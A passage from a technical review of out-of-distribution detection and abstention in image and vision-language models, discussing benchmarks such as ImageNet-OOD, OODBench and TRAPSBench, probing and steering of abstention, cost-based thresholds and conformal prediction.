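Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example of gains that don't transfer to other datasets. Their detector measures how far a picture's vector lies from the vectors of the known classes. Using only the directions of the vector that work best for a particular unknown dataset, instead of all directions, raised AUROC by over 10 points on average. But choosing the directions for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

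Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven detection methods on NINCO and found that many did not consistently beat the 2016 baseline, which uses the largest softmax probability. They also made simple synthetic images like those a faulty camera might produce. Surprisingly many detectors had trouble rejecting these images, especially detectors that did well on natural pictures.

A detector can also pass a test by recognizing differences in style, if the known and unknown pictures come from collections that were made differently. ImageNet-OOD is meant to prevent this. According to Liang and colleagues, it has 31,807 pictures from 637 classes, all taken from the larger collection that contains ImageNet, and people checked that no known class remained.

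Hu and colleagues ran a test in which the known pictures were black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes and the unknown ones were photographs. NegLabel did slightly worse than when the known pictures were ordinary photographs, but the online prototypes did slightly better, with an FPR95 of 10.7% instead of 12.8%. Because the online prototypes learn from the pictures they receive, they could be learning to tell sketches from photographs. That would help in this test, but not in a system where known and unknown objects both arrive as sketches.

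The opposite mistake is to reject an image of a known class because it looks unusual. ImageNet-A contains photographs that show ImageNet classes but were misclassified by an earlier classifier. When these are used as the known images, the threshold must be lowered to keep 95% of them, so FPR95 rises to 43.2% for NegLabel and 21.0% for the online prototypes.

### Medical images and new species

Far-OOD inputs are not always the easiest to detect. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* evaluates contrastive models trained on medical images, with two known classes in each test. The unknown inputs are images with a new diagnosis, images with a known diagnosis but a different image type or tissue, and everyday images from ImageNet. The table gives AUROC with the MCM score.

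| Model and known classes | New diagnosis | Different image or tissue | ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR: healthy retina, diabetic retinopathy | 53.9% | 42.4% | 76.4% |
| UniMedCLIP: healthy chest X-ray, pneumonia | 53.7% | 75.9% | 62.9% |
| QuiltNet: benign lung tissue, adenocarcinoma | 55.9% | 39.8% | 51.9% |

The new diagnoses are glaucoma and macular degeneration for the retina, COVID-19 pneumonia for the chest, and squamous cell carcinoma for the lung. All three results are close to chance. With 300 known and 300 unknown pictures in each test, random variation can move the AUROC by four or five points. The second column uses the stricter convention that a detector should flag a change in imaging, such as a CT scan given to a model that expects X-rays. An AUROC below 50% in that column means the altered pictures tend to get higher scores than the ordinary ones.

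Changing the prompts can make detection worse. With one version of more detailed clinical prompts, UniMedCLIP's AUROC for ImageNet pictures fell to 13.3%, meaning that the ImageNet picture scored higher than the real chest X-ray in about 87% of pairs. One proposed explanation is that some medical models put nearly all natural pictures into a single category with high confidence. Meta CLIP, which had little medical training, separated ImageNet pictures from medical ones with an AUROC of 99% but failed to classify the medical pictures.

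Training on 50 labelled pictures per class, together with detailed prompts, raised the AUROC for new diagnoses to between 69.5% and 77.9%. That is still far below the results on ordinary photographs, and a confident wrong answer could do the most harm when the diagnosis is new.

Results for new species look much better, but the method behind them has more information. Open-Insect is an insect recognition benchmark that separates known from unknown species by geography. According to *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, Open-Insect also has a test set of insects that probably belong to undescribed species. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean AUROC of 98.4% on the Central American part of Open-Insect, with 95.2% accuracy on the known species.

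The method learns from auxiliary insect species, which it treats as examples of what to reject. It draws a separate boundary around each known species, because an unknown beetle usually resembles one particular known beetle. It also stores prototypes of the auxiliary species and compares new inputs with them. The result suggests that a system with relevant examples can separate close lookalikes, but it doesn't show that CLIP could do so with only a list of names.

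### Are detectors answering the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the detection scores as well as the benchmarks. A user wants to know whether an input belongs to any known class. Confidence scores measure how strongly the model favors one known class over the others, and distance scores measure whether the input's vector is unusual. They argue that neither measures what the user wants to know, and that training a classifier only on the known classes gives it no incentive to learn this.

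A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, for instance, never needed the features that separate dogs from cats. When it was shown dogs, a distance score told them from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Conversely, a known picture with several correct labels can get a low confidence score and be wrongly flagged as novel. Confidence separated ImageNet pictures of this kind from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

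One piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that confidence scores do no better than chance on the "striped" class in Textures. But Bitterwolf and colleagues often found zebras in that class, so some of the high confidence may come from correctly recognizing a known class.

Even a perfect model of the known inputs can be a poor detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with numbers instead of pictures. Known inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that models the known numbers exactly gives the highest scores to numbers near 0. Another detector simply gives higher scores to smaller numbers, however far below 0 they are. If $X$ is a known number and $Y$ an unknown one, the second detector's AUROC is

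$$p = P(X<Y) = \Phi(\sqrt{2}) \approx 92.1\%$$

The first detector orders the pair correctly when $|X|<|Y|$, which means that $Y-X$ and $Y+X$ have the same sign. These two quantities are independent and each is positive with probability $p$, so its AUROC is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2 \approx 85.5\%$$

The second detector describes the known numbers very badly, but it does better because it reflects where the unknown numbers lie. Good detection depends on how likely an input is among unknown inputs compared with known ones.

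CLIP has learned about far more than the known classes. It recognised most of the photographs in the deleted-name test when the right name was on the list, so its vectors often contain the information needed to detect novel inputs. Li and colleagues accept that broad pre-training helps, but they found limits when they tested DINOv2, a large image model with internet-scale training. They trained a simple classifier on its vectors to separate known pictures from ImageNet-OOD pictures. Even this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, and the ordinary detectors, which had no unknown examples, did considerably worse.

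Another reply is to give the model the missing option. Li and colleagues tried this by training a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, plus an "unknown" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. NegLabel uses words as the extra options. The objection therefore applies fully to MCM, which only compares known classes with one another, and less to NegLabel, which compares them with these added words. But NegLabel's near-OOD results suggest that, like the extra class, it needs alternatives that resemble the novel inputs.

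### Is a category list the right test of novelty?

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) object to using categories at all. Traditional tests assume that researchers can list the classes in the training data and then find pictures of other classes. But for models trained on the web, the training data are often secret, so nobody can confirm that a class was absent, and concepts blend into one another. They argue that collecting pictures of very rare things doesn't solve this, because the model may still have trained on them and they may have little practical relevance.

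One definition of novelty is based on how well the model is likely to have learned an object. Under this definition, an object counts as OOD if it has little to do with the main content of the picture or appears in an unusual form. A toaster at the edge of a street scene and a crushed bicycle might both qualify, even though toasters and bicycles are common.

To find such objects, they estimate the pointwise mutual information between a picture $x$ and a description $c$:

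$$\log\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

Lin and colleagues show that, for a given picture, an ideally trained contrastive model gives a description a higher score the more often the two go together relative to chance. A low score can therefore serve as a sign of weakly learned content. Objects that several contrastive models flag form the hard part of the benchmark, and objects that the models disagree on form the easier part. After a human check, this gave the researchers about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, which they put to generative models.

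The query-set definition avoids much of their objection, because whether "zebra" is on the user's list doesn't depend on the training data, and anyone can check it. Blurred categories are still a problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues had to decide whether a Sumatran orangutan belongs to an ImageNet class whose label includes both "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species. They ruled that it couldn't count as unknown.

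The two definitions also call for different behaviour. Lin and colleagues would count the crushed bicycle as OOD, but a system with "bicycle" on its list should still accept it. A clear, typical photograph of a zebra is not OOD by their definition, but the system should reject it if "zebra" is missing from the list. OODBench is therefore a better test of whether a model recognises things under difficult conditions than of whether it rejects unlisted ones. Its construction is partly circular, because contrastive models select the objects that they score badly, and people check the selection only afterwards.

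### When no threshold works

Sekeh and Wisell claim that some unknown pictures pass any threshold that keeps the known ones, based on a short proof from October 2026. Let $m$ be the average score of known pictures, where the score is again the highest raw similarity. Unknown pictures are "hard" if their average score is at least $m-\eta$ for some small $\eta$.

The argument uses only the fact that a cosine similarity can't exceed 1. If the threshold is $\ell$, accepted pictures score at most 1 and rejected ones score below $\ell$. The average score therefore can't exceed (share accepted) × 1 + (share rejected) × $\ell$. Solving for the share accepted gives, for any threshold below $m-\eta$,

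$$\text{known accepted} \ge \frac{m-\ell}{1-\ell}, \qquad \text{unknown accepted} \ge \frac{m-\eta-\ell}{1-\ell}$$

The two guaranteed minimums differ by at most $\eta/(1-\ell)$, which is small when $\eta$ is small.

But a guaranteed minimum can be far below the actual rate. With values typical of CLIP, such as $m = 0.30$, $\eta = 0.02$ and $\ell = 0.20$, the theorem guarantees that the system accepts at least 12.5% of known pictures and 10% of unknown ones. A detector that accepted 95% of known pictures and 10% of unknown ones would meet both minimums. The minimums are more informative when matching pictures and names have similarities close to 1. With $m = 0.95$ and $\ell = 0.50$, they are 90% and 86%. CLIP's similarities are far lower, though Sekeh and Wisell expect adaptation to a task to raise them.

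The claim that no threshold can work is stronger than the proof supports, because the definition of "hard" ignores how much the scores vary. Suppose that both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation and that the averages differ by 0.02. Under the definition, the pictures are equally hard whatever that standard deviation is. But a threshold that keeps 95% of known pictures accepts about 84% of the unknown ones if the standard deviation is 0.03, and about 1% if it is 0.005.

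## Do models that answer in words say when nothing fits?

A generative model can write any name, so it doesn't have to call a zebra a horse. How much this helps depends on the question. A user may list the options ("Is this a cat, a dog or a horse?"), imply them ("What breed is this dog?", about a wolf) or give none ("What is this?"). In the first two cases, a good answer has to contradict the question.

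### When the right option is missing

In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran the closest equivalent of the deleted-name test. They started with MMBench, a multiple-choice test about pictures, and made 2,095 of its questions unsolvable. They deleted the correct option in 820, replaced the options with those of another question in 919, and swapped the picture in 356. They left out questions that GPT-4 could answer from the text alone and removed ambiguous ones by hand.

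A model passes an unsolvable question if it writes an answer such as "none of the above" or "I cannot answer", or if it names the correct answer even though that is no longer among the options. The main measure, dual accuracy, counts a pair of questions only if the model passes the unsolvable version and also solves the original, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. Each question is asked several times with the options in rotated order, and the model has to get it right every time.

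The table gives dual accuracy for the deleted-option questions under three prompts. One offers no help, one adds the option "None of the above", and one adds an instruction to give that answer if all the options are wrong. The "Original" column is accuracy on the ordinary questions with MMBench's usual prompt.

| Model | Original | No help | Extra option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM2-19B | 84.0% | 0.0% | 46.1% | 44.5% |
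| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0% | 4.5% | 29.4% | 25.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 50.5% | 29.9% | 55.1% |
| InternVL2-40B | 91.1% | 43.5% | 55.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7% | 32.2% | 49.0% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 47.8% | 49.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 83.2% | 45.6% | 57.8% | 59.3% |

Without help, CogVLM2 and LLaVA-OneVision almost always chose one of the wrong options when the right answer was removed. Under the same prompt, GPT-4o solved 80.2% of the original questions, and it passed both the original and the altered version for 45.6%. So it failed the altered version of about 43% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

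The rotation rule makes these figures look worse than what a user would experience. If three options remain and a model has an independent 85% chance of withholding an answer in each run, it passes all three runs only 61% of the time. Real runs are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller.

Adding an extra option or an instruction usually helps, but neither is reliable. The extra option cut LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score from 50.5% to 29.9%. With that prompt, the model also had to answer with just the option's letter, which may have stopped it from explaining that nothing fitted. The instruction cut the score of the small LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B from 22.2% to 0.1%.

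Plausible wrong options are harder to reject than absurd ones, much as near-OOD images are harder to reject than far-OOD ones. Without help, GPT-4o withheld an answer on 52.3% of questions with the correct option deleted, 70.0% of those with unrelated options and 90.2% of those with the wrong image. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the figures were 5.1%, 5.7% and 3.1%, so the absurdity of the question made little difference.

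Among contrastive classifiers, the more accurate ones were also somewhat better at rejecting unknown inputs. That link is weak among models that answer in words, where the correlation between accuracy on the original questions and accuracy on the unsolvable ones was at most about 0.4. Model size seems to matter more. With no help, InternVL2's dual accuracy on deleted options was 6.8% at 2 billion parameters, 28.5% at 8 billion and 43.5% at 40 billion. Miyai and colleagues also point out that developers of closed models such as GPT-4o train them to refuse some requests, while developers of open models mostly compete on benchmarks where every question has an answer.

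The newest of these models is Qwen2.5-VL, from early 2025. Later work keeps the format. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) includes "None of the above" in every question and tests 27 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash. This matches the extra-option column, the easier case for most models, but a user who leaves the right answer off a list will usually leave off "None of the above" too.

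### Is the model failing to see or failing to refuse?

A model might choose "four cows" for a picture of three because it miscounted, or because it picks an option whatever the picture shows. To separate these causes, Miyai and colleagues wrote the correct answer into the prompt, so the model could respond correctly without using the picture. In a typical prompt, the question is how many cows there are, the stated answer is three, and the options are two, four, eight and "None of the above".

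GPT-4o correctly chose "None of the above" for most kinds of question, so its remaining errors probably come more from misreading the image. LLaVA-NeXT-13B, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL did very badly even though the correct answer was among the choices, a problem that better image encoders would not fix.

If the fault lies in handling language, reasoning in words before answering should help these models more than the others. On the deleted-option questions, a prompt to think step by step raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's dual accuracy from 4.5% to 37.9% and LLaVA-NeXT-13B's from 17.8% to 42.8%. GPT-4o gained only two points and InternVL2-8B half a point. These results fit that explanation, though they cover only four models. The prompt also lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the original questions by eight points.

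### Naming a picture without a list

A model that answers without a list of options can still make two kinds of error. Shown an Alaskan malamute, it may write "husky", which is wrong, or "dog", which is true but less specific than the user wanted. Answering "dog" is a partial abstention, which CLIP can't make when its list contains only breeds. Whether it counts as an error depends on the purpose, since "dog" is good enough for sorting holiday photographs but useless for a register of breeds. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) uses training to address this trade-off between correctness and specificity.

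Free answers are also hard to score, because answers like "malamute", "Alaskan sled dog" and "a large husky-type dog" each have to be matched to a class. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) does this by comparing text vectors. The table shows accuracy on 31,250 ImageNet images with revised labels. In the middle column, the prompt contained the list, but answers outside it were assigned to a class in the same way instead of being counted as wrong.

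| Model | List in the prompt | List, other answers assigned | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 72.4% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.4% | – | 76.7% |

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL did better without a list of classes. When given a list, LLaVA-OneVision gave so many answers outside it that assigning those answers to classes recovered ten points. A generative model can therefore answer outside its list, unlike CLIP, but doing so doesn't show that it recognised that nothing on the list fits. The three scores in the last column are also 8 to 9 points lower with ImageNet's original labels.

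The scoring method would bring back the open-set problem if someone used it in a working system. Suppose the model correctly writes "zebra" and the list has only "cat", "dog" and "horse". The nearest text vector is probably "horse", so the program labels the zebra a horse and discards the correct answer. This error can't show up in the benchmark, because every picture in it belongs to a listed class. A better system would check whether the model's answer means the same as a listed name and reject it otherwise. But if the list contained dog breeds, that system would reject the correct answer "dog", a problem ZOC also had.

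### Letting a generative model suggest the names

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, give the generative model a smaller job. LLaVA suggests negative labels, and CLIP still does the detecting. For near-OOD inputs, their program shows LLaVA a typical picture of each known class and asks for other things it might be confused with. This worked poorly for far-OOD inputs, because the suggestions stayed too close to the picture. They therefore use a longer procedure:

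1. GPT-4 sorts the known classes into a few broad categories.
2. LLaVA suggests things that lie outside them, and the program keeps the suggestion least like the category.
3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws that thing.
4. LLaVA looks at the drawing and writes the final negative label.

With $K$ known classes and $L$ negative labels, the score is

$$S = \max_{i \le K} p_i \;-\; 0.25 \max_{K < j \le K+L} p_j$$

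where the probabilities $p$ come from CLIP's softmax over all $K+L$ names.

The far-OOD results don't justify much of the method's complexity. Xu and colleagues tested lists of birds, cars, foods and pets against the usual four far-OOD collections. Their method's average FPR95 was 1.43%, compared with 5.84% for MCM. But EOE, an earlier method in which a language model suggests names from text alone, reached 1.65% with the same number of names, and CLIP's highest raw similarity, with no negative labels, reached 1.59%. The new method did best for foods (1.12%, compared with 1.93% for raw similarity) but worse than raw similarity for pets (0.55%, compared with 0.20%). As in earlier tests, such narrow lists leave almost no room for improvement.

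### Familiar answers and missed details

If a photograph of a dog is edited to show five legs, a model might still answer "four" when asked how many legs the dog has. It may have missed the fifth leg, or detected it and still given the usual answer. The second effect is called a language prior, because text about dogs makes "four" likely before the model receives any picture.

Bayes' rule shows how the two combine. For a picture $x$,

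$$\frac{p(\text{four}\mid x)}{p(\text{five}\mid x)} = \frac{p(\text{four})}{p(\text{five})} \times \frac{p(x\mid \text{four})}{p(x\mid \text{five})}$$

If "four" is a thousand times likelier than "five" before the picture is taken into account, and the picture favours "five" by 50 to 1, "four" is still 20 times likelier. The model can give the same written answer because a blurry picture weakens the evidence for "five" or because the prior for "four" is strong.

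Generative models are probably more biased toward common descriptions than contrastive models are. As Lin and colleagues showed for OODBench, an ideally trained contrastive model ranks descriptions by how much more often they occur with the picture than chance would predict, so a description gains nothing from being common. A generative model learns to predict the text itself, so common descriptions still have an advantage. Real models fall short of both ideals, and this comparison doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

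If a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, changing the image or the prompt can help identify the cause. If enlarging or sharpening the fifth leg changes the answer to "five", weak visual evidence was at least part of the cause. If the model still answers "four" when the prompt states that the dog has five legs, weak visual evidence can't explain the error. Miyai and colleagues used the second approach to study refusals rather than altered objects.

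OODBench mainly tests the visual side. Its objects come from everyday pictures in COCO and LVIS and street scenes in nuScenes and Cityscapes. For each object, a model must answer separately whether the picture contains it and whether the picture does not contain it. The correct answers are opposite, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The hard part has about 18,000 questions on objects that both scoring models, CLIP and BLIP-2, flagged. The easier part has about 22,000 questions on objects where the two models disagreed.

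| Model | Ordinary objects | Easier part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini (version not stated) | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The benchmark paper is from 2026, but the models it tested are from 2024 and early 2025. Guessing alone would score 50%, so the raw scores understate the drop. If GPT-4o guessed on every question it couldn't answer, then it could answer about 84% of the questions on ordinary objects and 30% of the hard ones.

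Lin and colleagues write that every model's accuracy falls from ordinary objects to the easier part and again to the hard part, but Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard part than on the easier one. Its precision and recall also seem to be swapped in their table. Since "yes" and "no" are each the correct answer to half the questions, its accuracy on the hard part fits a recall of about 50%, not the printed 80%. Correcting this would strengthen their point that models overlook such objects. LLaVA-NeXT's recall fell from 84% on ordinary objects to 41% on hard ones.

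OODBench can't show whether a model misclassifies an object because of its priors about the scene or because the image has too little detail. A toaster at the edge of a street scene, for example, is both unexpected and small. The choice of scoring models made little difference when Lin and colleagues replaced one or both with other image-text models. The accuracy of the four models they retested on COCO pictures changed by at most 2.2 points.

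Step-by-step prompts gave no consistent benefit. They raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard part from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects from 92.0% to 78.1%.

### When the picture doesn't settle the question

Some questions have an answer that the picture doesn't show. *TUBench* (2024) tests models on such questions with still images, and *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses videos from a physics simulator. In some *TRAPSBench* pairs, one video shows the outcome, such as a ball rolling to its destination, while the other hides it behind a wall or stops before a chaotic tumble of balls or dice has settled. The model should answer the first and abstain on the second. Other pairs keep the full video and change the question, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that isn't there. The benchmark has 1,404 pairs in all.

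Their score multiplies accuracy on the answerable versions by the difference between two abstention rates:

$$\text{PECS} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{abstention when unanswerable} - \text{abstention when answerable})$$

A model that always abstains or never abstains scores zero. The table gives the abstention rate on unanswerable versions and the overall score under two prompts. The guided prompt includes an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient, while the standard prompt doesn't mention abstaining.

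| Model | Abstention, standard | PECS, standard | Abstention, guided | PECS, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 0.292 | 78% | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 0.199 | 83% | 0.564 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 0.246 | 66% | 0.441 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 0.126 | 64% | 0.447 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 10% | 0.064 | 57% | 0.400 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 0.160 | 76% | 0.215 |

Adding one instruction made the large models abstain much more often and left their accuracy almost unchanged, so they could evidently tell many of the answerable and unanswerable cases apart. But under the guided prompt, Gemma 4 also abstained on 25.6% of the answerable versions, up from 2.8%.

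The effect of the instruction allows a more charitable reading of the standard results, since someone who asks where a hidden ball will land without mentioning abstaining may want a best guess. But a best guess shouldn't include invented evidence. Pramono and colleagues classified about 100 confident wrong answers from each of six models, and 87% to 99% of them, depending on the model, described things that were not in the video.

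In the chaotic scenes, models abstained far more often when the question was faulty than when the video lacked the necessary visual evidence. Qwen3-VL Instruct abstained on 82% of the faulty questions and 13% of the cut-off videos, and GPT-5 Pro on 24% and 0.4%. The gap was much smaller for hidden outcomes. The faulty questions about chaotic scenes contained errors that a model could detect from the wording alone. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they come from an earlier run, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 32% of all unanswerable versions, compared with 49% in the main results.

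Extra reasoning before the answer had no consistent effect on abstention. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate from 34% to 49% under the standard prompt, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained less often than the ordinary version (29% compared with 38%). In about a quarter of the wrong answers sampled from Qwen3-VL's reasoning version, the reasoning included doubts that the final answer left out.

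None of the sixteen models is a frontier model of late 2026, and the figures for GPT-5 describe a system from 2025.

### What a probe can and can't prove

The written doubts suggest that a model can hold relevant information and not act on it. Pramono and colleagues looked for that information directly in Qwen3-VL-8B. At each of 37 layers, the model represents its input as a vector of activations, $h$. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates, from this vector alone, whether the question is unanswerable:

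$$p(\text{unanswerable}) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

The model stays frozen, and only $w$ and $b$ are learned. Each probe was trained on one kind of unanswerable input and tested on another, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising a wall. The last column below shows results for the same test on only the unanswerable inputs that the model had answered confidently, each paired with its answerable twin.

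| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC | Confident answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcomes | Faulty questions about chaotic scenes | 91.3% | 86.6% |
| Chaotic scenes | Hidden outcomes | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| Hidden outcomes | Chaotic scenes | 75.7% | 75.6% |
| Faulty questions about chaotic scenes | Faulty questions about hidden outcomes | 57.3% | 50.7% |

The last column tests the probe on cases where the model went on to give an answer. This control is important because the probe might otherwise merely detect that the model was about to abstain. For most combinations, the probe still worked on these cases. It also worked, unevenly, in Gemma 4 and LLaVA-Video.

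The figures are somewhat too high, because each comes from the best of 37 layers, chosen using the test labels. If all the layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about two standard errors above the true value. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real bias is probably smaller. Choosing the layer on separate data would remove it.

It is also unclear what the probe detects. It might detect a general sign of something odd in the video or the wording, which could carry over from one set to another without meaning "the evidence is insufficient". LLaVA-Video's results make this a serious concern because one of its probes reached 100% and another 52%. The perfect score may mean that the probe relied on some simple difference between the two sets.

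Even if the information is there, the model may not use it. A probe learns from labelled examples, which the model lacked when it wrote its answer. The classifier in Li and colleagues' DINOv2 experiment also learned from labelled examples.

Pramono and colleagues tested whether the information affects the output. They averaged the difference between activations for unanswerable and answerable inputs, then added this direction to the activations at layer 20 while the model wrote. Under the guided prompt, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the direction lowered abstention on unanswerable videos from 67% to 32%, so the direction does influence abstention. Under the standard prompt, adding it raised abstention only from 0% to 1%, and they infer that this prompt blocks the signal. That may be true of Qwen, but it isn't true of LLaVA-Video, whose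 abstention rose from 13% to 50% under the standard prompt.

In all these runs, the researchers knew in advance which videos were answerable and pushed the model towards the wrong behaviour. The results show that the direction affects whether the model abstains, but not that adding it to every input would make the model abstain on the right ones. *Dr. No* (2026) studies steering as a practical method and tests it on questions including those from Miyai and colleagues.

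Finally, a hidden ball is a different problem from an unlisted zebra, which is in plain view with only its name missing from the list. A model could represent very well that it can't see an outcome and still have no internal sign that the right option is absent. Miyai and colleagues' paired questions would allow a direct test, since they keep the picture the same and remove only the correct option.

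## How should a system abstain, and what does it cost?

Whatever signal a system uses to spot unknown inputs, someone has to decide how strong it must be before the system declines to answer. Abstaining more often prevents more errors but also withholds more correct answers. The best balance depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user compared with a missing one.

### When is an answer worth the risk?

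Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an abstention costs $a$ and an error costs $e$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it has an expected cost of $(1-p)e$. This is less than the cost of abstaining when

$$p > 1-\frac{a}{e}$$

If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 90%. If an error is five times as bad, the threshold is 80%. C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970.

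In the earlier three-name example, the unknown picture got 84% confidence, so the system rejects it under the first limit and accepts it under the second. It should reject the picture under both, because the true name isn't on the list and any name the model picks is wrong.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, which means that 84% of the answers with 84% confidence are right. A softmax over the query set can at best give the probability that a name is right if the picture shows a known class. The probability the rule needs is

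$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{known}) \times P(\text{right}\mid\text{known})$$

Even if the 84% were the correct probability that the label is right for a known picture, the system should answer at the 80% limit only if the picture had at least a 95% chance of being known (0.80/0.84). Calibrating the softmax on known pictures doesn't provide that chance, which also depends on how common unknown inputs are.

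### Risk and coverage

A user who has a labelled sample that includes unknown inputs can choose a threshold without trusting the probabilities. For each threshold, coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The table shows five points on the curve for the first section's ten invented photographs of cats, dogs, horses and other things. The last three columns give the total penalty if an abstention counts as 1 and an error counts as 10, 5 or 2.

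| Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Error costs 10 | Error costs 5 | Error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 0% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 20% | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.70 | 60% | 17% | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 25% | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| None | 100% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 8 |

When an error carries a penalty of 5, the formula recommends a threshold of 0.80, but 0.90 gives a lower total penalty because it rejects the zebra, which scored 0.88 as a "horse". The zebra also causes a bump in the curve, where risk falls slightly as the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.70 and the system accepts another correct answer.

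Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, but this average can hide the part of the curve a user cares about. In Miller and colleagues' deleted-name test, which leaves out ordinary misclassifications, CLIP's risk falls to 5% only if the system answers no more than about 1.4% of the inputs. The curve would change with the share of unknown inputs.

### Setting a threshold without labelled unknowns

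Most users have no labelled unknown images, but they can still choose the threshold that accepts 95% of a labelled sample of known images, as FPR95 does. This limits how many known images the system rejects, but not how many unknown images it accepts. Some methods for unlabelled data set the threshold at a fixed value, such as half the maximum score, or at the average score. The average is a strange choice if nearly all the images are known, since it may still reject about half of them.

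Li, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Retraining* (2026), estimate the threshold from the unlabelled pictures themselves:

1. A frozen model such as CLIP gives each picture a score based on entropy.
2. A Box-Cox transform, $(s^\lambda-1)/\lambda$, makes the skewed distribution of scores more symmetrical.
3. The program fits two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves to the transformed scores, one for known pictures and one for unknown ones, each with its own mean and variance.
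4. It chooses a threshold that balances recognising known classes against rejecting unknown ones, and converts it back to the original scale.

The method does this twice. After the first pass, it takes the pictures that look most clearly unknown, finds the main directions their vectors share, and partly removes those directions from every picture's vector. It then computes new scores and a new threshold. The model needs no further training. In tests with CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN on nine benchmarks, the method reportedly matched or beat methods that retrain the model.

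Together, the two curves and the cost rule give a score threshold for answering. Suppose that known pictures have a mean transformed score of 3 and unknown ones a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the system always names known pictures correctly. If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, the system should answer when the picture is at least 90% likely to be known. With one unknown picture in ten, the threshold is 1.5, halfway between the means. It rises to 2.2 with one in two and falls to 0.7 with one in a hundred.

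All this depends on the two curves matching the known and unknown inputs. *Beyond Retraining* assumes that they do, but a fit to unlabelled scores can't confirm it. If unknown inputs are rare, the second curve may instead describe known animals in odd poses. A zebra that scores like a horse will fall under the curve for known animals.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction returns a set of names instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right name. It needs $n$ labelled pictures that the model didn't train on:

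1. For each of these pictures, compute $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the true name.
2. Sort these values and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will tolerate. Call it $q$.
3. For a new picture, return every name whose probability is at least $1-q$.

With 99 pictures and $\alpha = 10\%$, $q$ is the 90th smallest value. If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The value therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set contains the true name. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated. A system can answer when the set has exactly one name and abstain otherwise, but the 90% applies across all the sets, not to the one-name sets alone.

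The guarantee assumes that the new picture and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probability of getting them. An unknown picture breaks this assumption, and no set can contain its true name because that name isn't on the list. If $q$ is 0.7, a name needs a probability of at least 30% to enter the set. A zebra that gets 84% for "horse" therefore produces a set containing only "horse", which looks like a certain answer. If one input in ten is unknown and the known ones still resemble the labelled sample, the share of sets with the true name falls from about 90% to about 81%.

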